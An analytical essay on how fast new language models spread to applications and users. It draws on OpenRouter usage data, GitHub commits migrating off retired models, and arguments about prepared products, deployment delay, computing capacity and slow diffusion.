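OpenRouter is a marketplace that resells access to hundreds of models through a single API. Customers change models by replacing one name in the request. OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model processes, and *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) used these figures to follow 249 models from 11 January to 11 April 2025.

Fradkin examined the releases of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Use of each model jumped at first and leveled off within a few weeks, although use of Gemini 2.5 Pro kept growing more slowly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly replaced its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while use of GPT-4o and the DeepSeek and Llama models did not visibly change. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap, was soon used more than any model Fradkin compared it with, but use of those other models did not fall as its use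 grew.

This is an *interrupted time-series* analysis. The researcher treats the trend before an event as a guide to what would have happened without it, and attributes any break in the trend to the event. If a model processed 10 billion tokens a day for weeks and only 4 billion a day after its successor's release, the estimated effect is a loss of 6 billion. Fradkin judged the breaks from graphs and named two important assumptions:

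- Nothing else happened at the same time that could have changed demand as much.
- The release did not lead people to start or stop using OpenRouter.

Both are doubtful here. Anthropic released Claude Code on the same day as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some programmers may have left OpenRouter to try it. Gemini 2.0 Flash may have attracted customers who had been buying models elsewhere, which would look like new demand. The marketplace also grew about fivefold during the study, so a new model could gain usage without taking any from older ones. These problems affect estimates of where a model's users came from more than estimates of how quickly they arrived.

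OpenRouter's data cover only part of the market, leaving out ChatGPT and, as far as Fradkin could tell, Cursor. Programming and role-play (conversations with invented characters) make up an unusually large share of its traffic.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, extended the analysis to December 2025. They found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost exactly as much use as Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained. None of the ten most used models in December existed in February.

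Totals like these do not prove that individual applications switch models, because applications built on old models might be losing customers to newer applications. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, checked this with records of 277 applications from April 2025 to November 2026. For 77 models that were among the most capable tenth when they appeared, they separated the share lost over half a year because applications used the model less from the share lost because the applications' sizes changed. Applications using the model less accounted for 116% of the total loss. The figure exceeds 100% because applications that relied on older models grew slightly faster than the rest, which offset some of the loss.

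A leading new model typically became one of an application's ten most used models a week after it reached OpenRouter. In coding applications, this usually happened in the same week the model reached OpenRouter. The model's share within an application peaked after about four weeks. These figures exclude applications that never took up the model, so they measure how fast applications switch but not how many do.

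The market as a whole takes longer to settle. Zhang and colleagues describe a model's share in week *t* with this equation:

ln *s*ₜ = *ρ* ln *s*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *ρ*) ln *S*ₜ

Here *s* is the actual share and *S* is the share the model would have if every customer could switch immediately. They estimate *ρ* at 0.88, so the remaining gap (measured in logarithms) shrinks by 12% each week. Half of the adjustment takes five and a half weeks, and by the same formula 90% takes about 18 weeks.

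The speed also depends on the type of work. A leading model's share of tokens halves in 9 weeks for programming, 22 weeks for legal work and 29 weeks for role-play. In translation, a model's share does not fall during its first year.

### Users who keep the older model

Some customers keep using an older model even when most switch to a newer one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost many users to Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, but Demirer and colleagues found that demand for the older model remained substantial.

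*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied such users with OpenRouter's records of more than 100 trillion tokens. The authors, who work at OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, could see when each request was made, which model answered it and how long it was, but not the text.

Each model's users were grouped into *cohorts* by the month they started using it, and the number who came back was measured in later months. Users who skip a month are counted again when they return, so a cohort can grow from one month to the next. Most cohorts shrank quickly, but about 40% of users who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still using that model in month five. Later cohorts of the same models kept substantially fewer of their users.

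Aubakirova and colleagues call their explanation the Cinderella "Glass Slipper" effect. Some customers have a valuable task that no existing model can do, so they try each new model on it. When one works, they build their software, data and habits around it. They then have little reason to rebuild around another model that can do the same task. Customers whose task remains unsolved keep moving from model to model.

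Suppose an insurer wants a model to read handwritten accident reports. The first three models make too many mistakes, but the fourth is good enough. The insurer writes prompts for it, trains its staff and connects it to the claims system. Switching to a slightly more accurate fifth model would mean repeating much of that work, which the small improvement might not justify. Customers like this insurer tend to arrive as soon as a suitable model appears, which would explain why the earliest cohorts last longest.

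Gemini 2.0 Flash had no such lasting cohort of users, even though Fradkin saw its use rise very quickly. Rapid early growth is therefore weak evidence that a model has solved a problem for its users.

The explanation is plausible, but the data cannot confirm it, because the researchers did not know what the loyal users were doing. People who try a model in its first month may also be more committed users in general. The measure also counts anyone who returns, however little they use the model. A programmer who does nearly all new work with a successor but runs one script on the old model each month still counts as retained. A model can therefore keep 40% of an early cohort while its share of tokens collapses.

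Old versions also remain in use outside OpenRouter. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) examined requests to open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025 through AI Ping, which measures and routes such requests. DeepSeek's older V3 and R1 models together received 32% of the requests in the published comparison, ahead of the newer V3.2 with about 25%. The figures cover a single quarter, so they do not show whether customers were already switching to newer models. Li and colleagues suggest that a company may keep using a version that has passed its tests even after stronger ones appear.

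*GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility* (2025), by Ueno, Kogo and colleagues at IBM Japan, describes the work that such a company avoids. Developers first change the API call and check that the new model responds. They then repeat the tests from the original release and revise the prompts until the answers are acceptable again. The team expected this last step to take as much prompt work as a new application, but did not measure it. Their experiments used a small model that is now old.

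### Applications that wait for a shutdown

Applications can't use a commercial model forever, because every request fails once the supplier retires it. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) used these retirements to study when developers act. Kim searched public GitHub projects for commits whose messages mentioned a retired model together with a word such as "migrate" or "deprecated". Of 22,555 commits, 5,139 matched an official retirement by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and 3,933 of those concerned models that were already retired.

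In that last group, 72% of the commits came after the shutdown. But a commit can mention a retired model without replacing it, for example by updating a list of models in a manual. Two people therefore read a sample of 300 commits and found that only 62% were real migrations. False matches were more common before a shutdown than after it, so the 72% figure understates the share of migrations that came after the shutdown.

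Kim corrected for this by *reweighting*, which means counting each group of commits in proportion to the share that were real migrations. Take 100 commits, of which 28 came before the shutdown and 72 after. At illustrative rates of 40% real for the early commits and 70% for the late ones, there are about 11 early migrations and 50 late ones, so 82% are late. Kim used separate rates for each supplier and got the same result, an estimated 82% of real migrations after the shutdown, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%.

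A late migration does not always mean that an application had broken. The two readers classified 40% of the real late migrations as repairs to a running service, 45% as planned changes that mentioned no failure, and 14% as tidying up lists of models. Repairs after a shutdown therefore made up roughly a third of all real migrations. Some failures were easy to miss, such as when an application for recognizing dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

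Longer notice seems to help developers migrate on time. Anthropic usually gave 60 to 114 days, and 89% of migrations from its models came late. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, only about 13% of migrations came late. But developers had to rewrite code to leave the Assistants API, which may have made them plan ahead. For one GPT-4 preview model, 97% of migration commits came late despite six months' notice.

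In 94% of the migrations the developer had to edit source code, which Kim takes as a sign that the model's name was written directly into the program. The amount of new code depended on what the application did:

| Type of application | Migrations | Median files changed | Median lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 3,056 | 2 | 6 |
| Agents and tools | 506 | 5 | 63 |
| Retrieval | 307 | 7 | 155 |
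| Fine-tuned model | 62 | 14 | 693 |

Fine-tuned applications need the most work because the developer has to repeat the extra training on the new model. The exact figures for the larger applications are uncertain. Among the migrations that the two readers confirmed, prompt-only applications still needed about 7 lines, but the medians for the other three types were between 224 and 411.

### Why both findings can be true

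Moving off a retired model is different from adopting a better one. Kim left out commits made more than 30 days before a retirement was announced, so the 82% excludes projects that had upgraded promptly and covers only those still using an old model near the end of its life.

In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounted for more than 80% of OpenRouter's revenue from paid models, according to Zhang and colleagues. It lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February. Anthropic shut down the old model eight months later, on 28 October. Of the 335 GitHub commits that Kim matched to this retirement, 91% came after the shutdown, but Kim's search did not cover projects that had switched before mid-July.

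The studies also count different things. OpenRouter counts tokens, so one busy coding agent can outweigh thousands of small programs, while Kim gives a hobby project and a popular product the same weight. Zhang and colleagues found that a model typically retains only 2.5% of its peak share of OpenRouter traffic when its supplier issues the final retirement notice, but many projects may still depend on it.

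Zhang and colleagues suggest an economic reason for the difference. Large customers recover the cost of testing a new model sooner. Suppose the tests take $2,000 of staff time and the new model cuts the bill by 10%. A company that spends $100,000 a month on models would recover the cost in six days, while an application with a bill of $100 a month would need almost 17 years.

The work of testing probably does not explain most of the delays on GitHub, though. The median commit added 14 lines and deleted six, and only 4.5% of the commit messages mentioned any evaluation or tests. Many of these developers seem to have switched models without much testing, so they could have done it months earlier. More likely, nobody was paying attention to a program that appeared to work. Kim also found no improvement with experience. Projects that went through several retirements were late 73% of the time,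 both at the first one and afterwards.

Larger companies probably fall between these extremes, but the evidence about them is thinner. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites figures showing that, over one year, 66% of business teams upgraded to a newer model from a supplier they already used and 11% changed suppliers, so at least 23% did neither. Demirer and colleagues found in Microsoft Azure's records up to June 2025 that more than half of firms used only one model in a given month. Most of the others sent over 90% of their work to a single model, so they were probably experimenting with the other models.

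### Which applications resemble prepared products

Cursor, Bolt and Devin have more in common with the coding applications on OpenRouter than with most of the projects on GitHub. They buy large amounts of model output, compete for users who follow new releases, and employ people to test each model. The closest matches are the coding tools Cline and Roo Code, the two largest applications in Fradkin's data. Their users were sending much of their work to Gemini 2.5 Pro within weeks of its release, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained the most popular model in both.

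A product does not belong in this group just because its software makes models interchangeable. In 115 of the GitHub migrations, the application already sent its requests through a layer designed for switching models, yet 70% of those migrations came after the shutdown, about the same share as for other applications. A model selector gets a new model to users quickly only if someone adds the model or users choose it themselves.

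Products built for future models also tend to be harder to move to a new model. Most are agents or use retrieval, and some of the companies train their own models. Cognition had to rebuild Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Harvey's case-law model had no easy upgrade when general models overtook it. These companies switch quickly because a better model is worth a great deal to them, even though each switch takes more work than changing a model's name in the code.

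It is harder to judge how fast Harvey and CoCounsel change models. Demirer and colleagues list legal work among the uses that adopt new models quickly, while Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model's share declines less than half as fast in legal work as in programming. Both results are weak evidence about large law firms that pay Harvey to review mergers, because those firms are very different from OpenRouter's customers. Legal work accounted for under 1% of the tokens that OpenRouter classified, and in late 2025 its users paid an average of only 16 cents per million input tokens. Zhang and colleagues expect businesses that have formally tested a model within their own systems to change more slowly than OpenRouter's customers, which is consistent with Fable 5's low share of business spending a month after its return.

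## Whether prepared products would carry a sudden jump to users

The basic argument for a fast spread is that much of the slow work is already done. Law firms have contracts with Harvey, programmers have installed Cursor and Claude Code, and banks have given Devin access to their code. If a supplier released a much better model, the makers of these products could add it to a menu or make it the default, and customers would receive it as an update without having to find a vendor or install anything.

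A change to ChatGPT in 2025 supports this argument. Almost a year after OpenAI introduced "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. GPT-5 then automated the choice of when to think, and use rose dramatically, according to AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They cite the low figure to show that having access to a capability doesn't mean using it. But the increase after GPT-5 suggests that a product can get many more people to use a capability by making the choice for them.

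### The sonic boom

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the value of AI might jump suddenly even without prepared products. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that chatbots would develop into a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that would join a company like a new employee, read its documents, message colleagues, use the same software as them and work alone on a project for weeks. To do this, it would need to learn the company's context, stay coherent during long tasks and operate a computer.

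Aschenbrenner expected models that came before the drop-in worker to require much "schlep", the tedious work of changing workflows and building infrastructure around them. A drop-in worker would need much less, because it could use the tools and procedures a company already has for people. If the schlep takes longer than the models take to improve, many companies will still be integrating earlier models when the drop-in worker arrives. He called the resulting jump in economic value a "sonic boom".

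Suppose an insurer starts an 18-month project to connect a model that can do 30% of its claims work. After 12 months a new model comes out that can do 80% of the work and needs only a month of onboarding. The insurer abandons the project, and the share of its claims work done by AI jumps from 0% to 80% in month 13, even if models improved steadily throughout the year.

On this view, prepared products could help with intermediate models but would matter less once the drop-in worker existed. Aschenbrenner named Devin as an early glimpse of such a worker, though he did not know how well it worked. Devin became useful to large companies as models improved. But Cognition, which makes Devin, still has dozens of engineers adjusting its prompts, tools and safeguards for different models, so some of the work of adapting models seems to have moved from the customer to the company selling the agent.

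*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes a stronger version of the argument, in which very capable systems might adapt to each organization, learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems. Agents can already do part of this. For example, SpaceX used Grok Build's own agents to rewrite one of the product's main windows in weeks. An agent could also write the software that connects it to an insurer's claims system, but it could not accept new data terms on the insurer's behalf unless someone authorized it to. Aschenbrenner himself thought regulation and social choices could slow the rollout in medicine and law.

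### The normal-technology reply

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, makes the best-known argument for slow diffusion. It separates *invention*, the development of new AI methods, from *innovation*, the development of products that use them. *Adoption* is a person's or organization's decision to use a product, and *diffusion* is the wider social process by which adoption grows. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with a new language model, a legal research tool built on it, and the work of convincing law firms to use the tool.

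Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods could improve suddenly. They do not expect sudden economic effects, because someone still has to build applications, and people and organizations still have to change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Prepared products shorten the time needed to build applications, but by this argument diffusion would still be slow, however quickly the products were ready.

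In his July 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology), Narayanan responded to the idea of a drop-in worker with the example of factory electrification. Factory owners first used electricity as a drop-in replacement for the central steam engine, which brought little benefit. The large gains came about 40 years later, after they had rearranged factories around assembly lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. He expects organizations to need decades to adapt to AI too, unless something such as self-improving AI breaks the pattern.

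The comparison is imperfect because an agent can help redesign the work around it, whereas an electric motor could not suggest a better factory layout or help build one. An agent that does an employee's job could also save a company money without any redesign. But Narayanan's example still shows that a technology can fit into an old workflow and leave most of its value unused.

He also distinguished accuracy from reliability. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, so a company can safely give it those. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task 30% of the time, so someone has to check everything. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose steeply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. A large jump in test scores may therefore lead to a smaller jump in the work people can hand over.

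Coding is the hardest case for the view that new capabilities reach users slowly, because coding agents have spread quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, divide software work into deciding what to build, building it and delivering it. AI shortens the building stage, but engineers still have to understand what customers need and take responsibility for the result. The essay cites *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which found that agents increased the lines of code written eightfold but releases by only 30%.

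A simple formula shows why the gains can differ so much. If coding takes a fraction *f* of the work and AI makes it *s* times as fast, total output is multiplied by:

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

Narayanan guesses that coding and debugging were about a third of the work. Even if AI made that third instantaneous, output would rise by only 50%. Earlier studies put coding at 9% to 61% of developers' time, which would limit the rise in output to about 10% and 156% respectively. An eightfold increase in coding speed would produce the observed 30% rise if coding took about 26% of the work, but the eightfold figure is based on lines of code, which are only a rough measure of speed.

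The fraction *f* can grow as models take over more of the work. For example, Claude Code's auto mode took over permission checks. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people will move on to harder decisions, and that society can choose to keep them accountable.

Their evidence is also more about output than how soon people start using a new capability. *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* describes a survey of more than 300 software developers, most of whom had moved from writing code to instructing agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that coding assistants took one to four years to become widespread among developers. In healthcare, systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training.

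Medicine has good reasons for this delay. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which often means the doctor already suspects an infection. Even with a better model, the product would still have needed testing with real patients.

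### A formula for the delay

The delay between a model's public release and its regular use by a particular customer is roughly:

delay = max(0, *B* − *L*) + *E* + *U*

- *B* is the time a company needs to build or adapt its product after it first gets the model.
- *L* is its early-access lead, the time between first access and public release.
- *E* is the time the customer takes to enable the model, including legal and security checks.
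- *U* is the time people need to learn to use it regularly.

The first term is the release-to-product lag, and *E* + *U* is the product-to-use lag. Once *L* is as long as *B*, more early access cannot reduce the first term, which is already zero. The known dates for CoCounsel, Bolt and Harvey give these values:

| Product and model | Public release of the model | Launch or announcement in the product | max(0, *B* − *L*) | *E* | *U* |
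|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCounsel, GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 1 March 2023 | 0 days | 0 days at Fisher Phillips | Partly before launch for testers |
| Bolt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 3 October 2024 | 105 days | Almost none | Up to 2 weeks for one customer |
| Harvey, Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | About 0 days | Up to 84 days for firms that required zero data retention | Unknown |

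CoCounsel took 166 days to build, but Casetext had a lead of 179 days. If StackBlitz got early access in June, as Contrary Research reports, its lead was at most 19 days, and Bolt took between 105 and 124 days to build. Bolt then reached users very quickly because anyone could open the website and type a request.

Harvey was ready for Fable 5 on its first day, but some of its customers were not. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned that Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule overrode companies' existing zero-retention agreements. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the rule applied on every platform, so customers could not avoid it by using the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

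A law firm that waited for Harvey's zero-retention exemption might have had to wait until 1 September. If its lawyers then took four to six weeks to start giving the model harder work, as developers did in Cursor's data, the total delay would be 112 to 126 days. Early Bolt customers waited about as long, although StackBlitz still had to build the product when the model came out.

Preparation mainly reduces *B*, so it cuts the total wait by a larger percentage when *E* and *U* are short. Suppose a company without early access can reduce *B* from 120 days to three. A programmer who enables the model in a day and learns to use it in 35 would wait 39 days instead of 156, or 75% less. A law firm that needs 84 days for approval and 180 for training would wait 267 days instead of 384, or 30% less.

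Existing contracts and habits can shorten the other terms too, as an earlier opt-in did for Harvey customers when Fable 5.1 came out. But *The Deployment Wall* (2026), a paper on AI in companies, draws on older research that held that a better technology in an unprepared organization does worse than a weaker one in a prepared organization. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) similarly found that companies that had adopted ChatGPT differed greatly in how many employees used it, how intensively they used it, and what they used it for.

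Some customers may even have good reason to wait longer when models improve faster. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a company that can deploy AI fully, run a small pilot or wait for the next model. Full deployment has a cost the company cannot recover, and the installed system captures only a share *ρ* of later improvements without another such investment. Faster expected progress makes waiting more attractive relative to deploying now if:

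*k* × *P* > *ρ* × (*k* + *d*)

Here *k* is the company's current ability to use AI, *d* is what it would learn from deploying now, and *P* is the probability that deployment will be profitable later if it waits. With *k* = 1, *d* = 0.5 and *P* = 0.9, the dividing line is *ρ* = 0.6. Expecting faster progress gives a company more reason to wait if its system would capture 40% of future gains, but more reason to deploy now if it would capture 80%. Products that can switch models easily raise this share, *ρ*, so they may persuade customers to commit earlier.

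Tewari, an investor at Omega Venture Partners, built the model from theory and left out competition between companies, which could push them to deploy sooner. However, advice given to customers in June 2026 was close to the model's conclusion. In *Should Your Team Enable Claude Fable 5 Before June 22, 2026?*, Haseeb (2026) told teams to enable Claude Fable 5 for evaluation but not to standardize on it yet. A new AI model can therefore appear in many customers' products within days while doing little of the customers' regular work.

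### If nobody outside the laboratory has early access

Several of the fastest launches depended on early access. If a laboratory kept a capability jump secret until release day, *L* would fall to zero and every outside company would need the whole of *B*. CoCounsel's first term would then have been 166 days.

Casetext was building a new product, but a company that already has a working one may need only a few days to test a new model and switch to it. The OpenRouter applications that adopted a leading model typically did so within about a week. Some of their developers may have had early access, but anyone can use a model once it is on OpenRouter. The laboratory's own products would also be ready, because its staff could prepare them in secret.

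Secrecy would therefore delay a product by days or weeks if it only needed to switch models, and by months if it needed rebuilding. A laboratory can keep a model secret and still give some outsiders access, as Casetext's confidential tests with lawyers showed. But a laboratory that feared misuse or leaks might refuse even limited access, and CoCounsel's lack of delay would then be a poor guide.

### If the jump is larger than expected, or different

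Companies prepare for the abilities they expect models to gain. Even so, Cognition had to rebuild Devin for Sonnet 4.5, and Harvey needed about six months to move to cloud agents. If a model suddenly became excellent at planning laboratory experiments, an editor or a contract database would be little help to a biologist, who would need connections to instruments and a way to check the plans for safety.

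A better model can also need less preparation than its predecessor. Eric Simons of StackBlitz told Evil Martians that Claude 3.5 Sonnet required infrastructure an order of magnitude different from what earlier models needed. General tools, such as a browser, a file system and an isolated computer, can support many abilities their makers did not foresee.

How well a prepared product suits a new model probably depends on how the model has improved. A model that does the same work more reliably can run in the existing product, though it may make some review screens unnecessary, but a model with a new kind of ability needs new tools and new customers. In the extreme case Aschenbrenner imagined, the model could build many of the missing tools itself, but no product has yet demonstrated this without considerable help from engineers.

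### Failed products and the bias toward success

Cursor, Bolt and Harvey are famous because a suitable model arrived while they were still in business. Founders who prepared for the wrong ability, or ran out of money too soon, are rarely interviewed. StackBlitz nearly became one of these failures, and Anysphere might have too if its founders had stayed with computer-aided design. Looking only at the successes therefore overstates a founder's chances and probably understates the usual wait for a suitable model.

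Users need only one company in a market to be ready for a jump. If each of *n* companies independently has a chance *q* of being ready, the chance that at least one is ready is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* = 5%, this is 92% for 50 companies and 23% for five. A crowded market such as coding could therefore have a ready product even if nearly all its companies were unprepared, while a specialized one, such as software for air traffic control, might have none.

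Real bets are not independent, because founders copy one another and many rent the same models. If all 50 companies made the same wrong prediction, having 50 of them would hardly help. A company that succeeded would also need enough staff and money to serve the customers of those that failed. Survivorship is therefore a stronger objection to recommending the strategy to founders than to the idea that a jump would reach users quickly in popular markets.

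### Computing capacity and price

A product can offer a new model immediately only if the model's supplier has enough computers to run it. Suppose the new model needs twice as much computing per token as the old one, and the supplier can spare 20% of its computers. The supplier can then run the new model for only 10% of its previous token traffic. Prepared products cannot raise this limit, and they would reach it sooner if they all switched on the same day.

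Companies respond by raising prices, limiting use or restricting a model to certain plans. GitHub offered Fable 5 to Copilot customers on its Pro+, Max, Business and Enterprise plans and charged them Anthropic's list price. Harvey told customers that it would monitor usage and cost during the early access period. These measures may have reduced use even where the product and the customer were ready.

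The price per token can make the problem look worse than it is. GitHub found that Fable 5 used fewer tokens than earlier Opus models for equivalent coding work. In legal work, though, it still cost far more per task. By September, Harvey reported that Fable 5.1 did thorough work at its lowest reasoning setting with roughly half the output tokens.

Scarce computing capacity tends to go first to people whose work justifies the cost. A few of them could have large effects, good or bad, long before most users had access. The cheaper Opus 5 arrived quickly, which suggests that ordinary users would wait weeks or a few months, but a jump that needed far more computing could take longer to reach them.

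### When the new model replaces the product

A better model can also make a product built for it unnecessary. The *subsumption window* is the time between a product's launch and when a model can do the product's core job on its own. This window was short for a tool that only repaired JSON, but it may be longer for a product with private data, a good interface or customer trust.

A better model can both help a company and threaten it. Anton Osika, the chief executive of Lovable, reported that Claude 4 fixed most of the errors the company had seen in its app builder. Lovable's customers benefited at once, but its competitors could use the same model and no longer needed to solve those problems themselves.

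Users may still get the capability sooner when a model replaces a product. A person who already has ChatGPT or Claude can try a new ability on release day, whether or not a startup survives. For an individual writing a small program, this can make *B* and *E* almost zero. But the person may still take weeks to discover what the model can do, as the slow adoption of thinking models showed.

Switching products takes more work for an organization. A law firm that left Harvey for Claude would have to approve a new supplier, connect its documents, keep its clients' files separate and retrain its lawyers. Even Freshfields' direct agreement with Anthropic included developing new legal applications. If Harvey also adopts the new model, the firm may get it sooner by staying, even if it later decides that it is paying for software it no longer needs.

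Fear of replacement could also reduce the number of products ready for the next jump. A startup that spends $1 million on a product and then earns $200,000 a month after other costs needs five months to break even. If it expects a new model to do the same job after four months, it has little reason to start. Better coding agents have the opposite effect because they make products cheaper to build. If they cut the initial cost to $400,000, the startup breaks even in two months, before the new model arrives.
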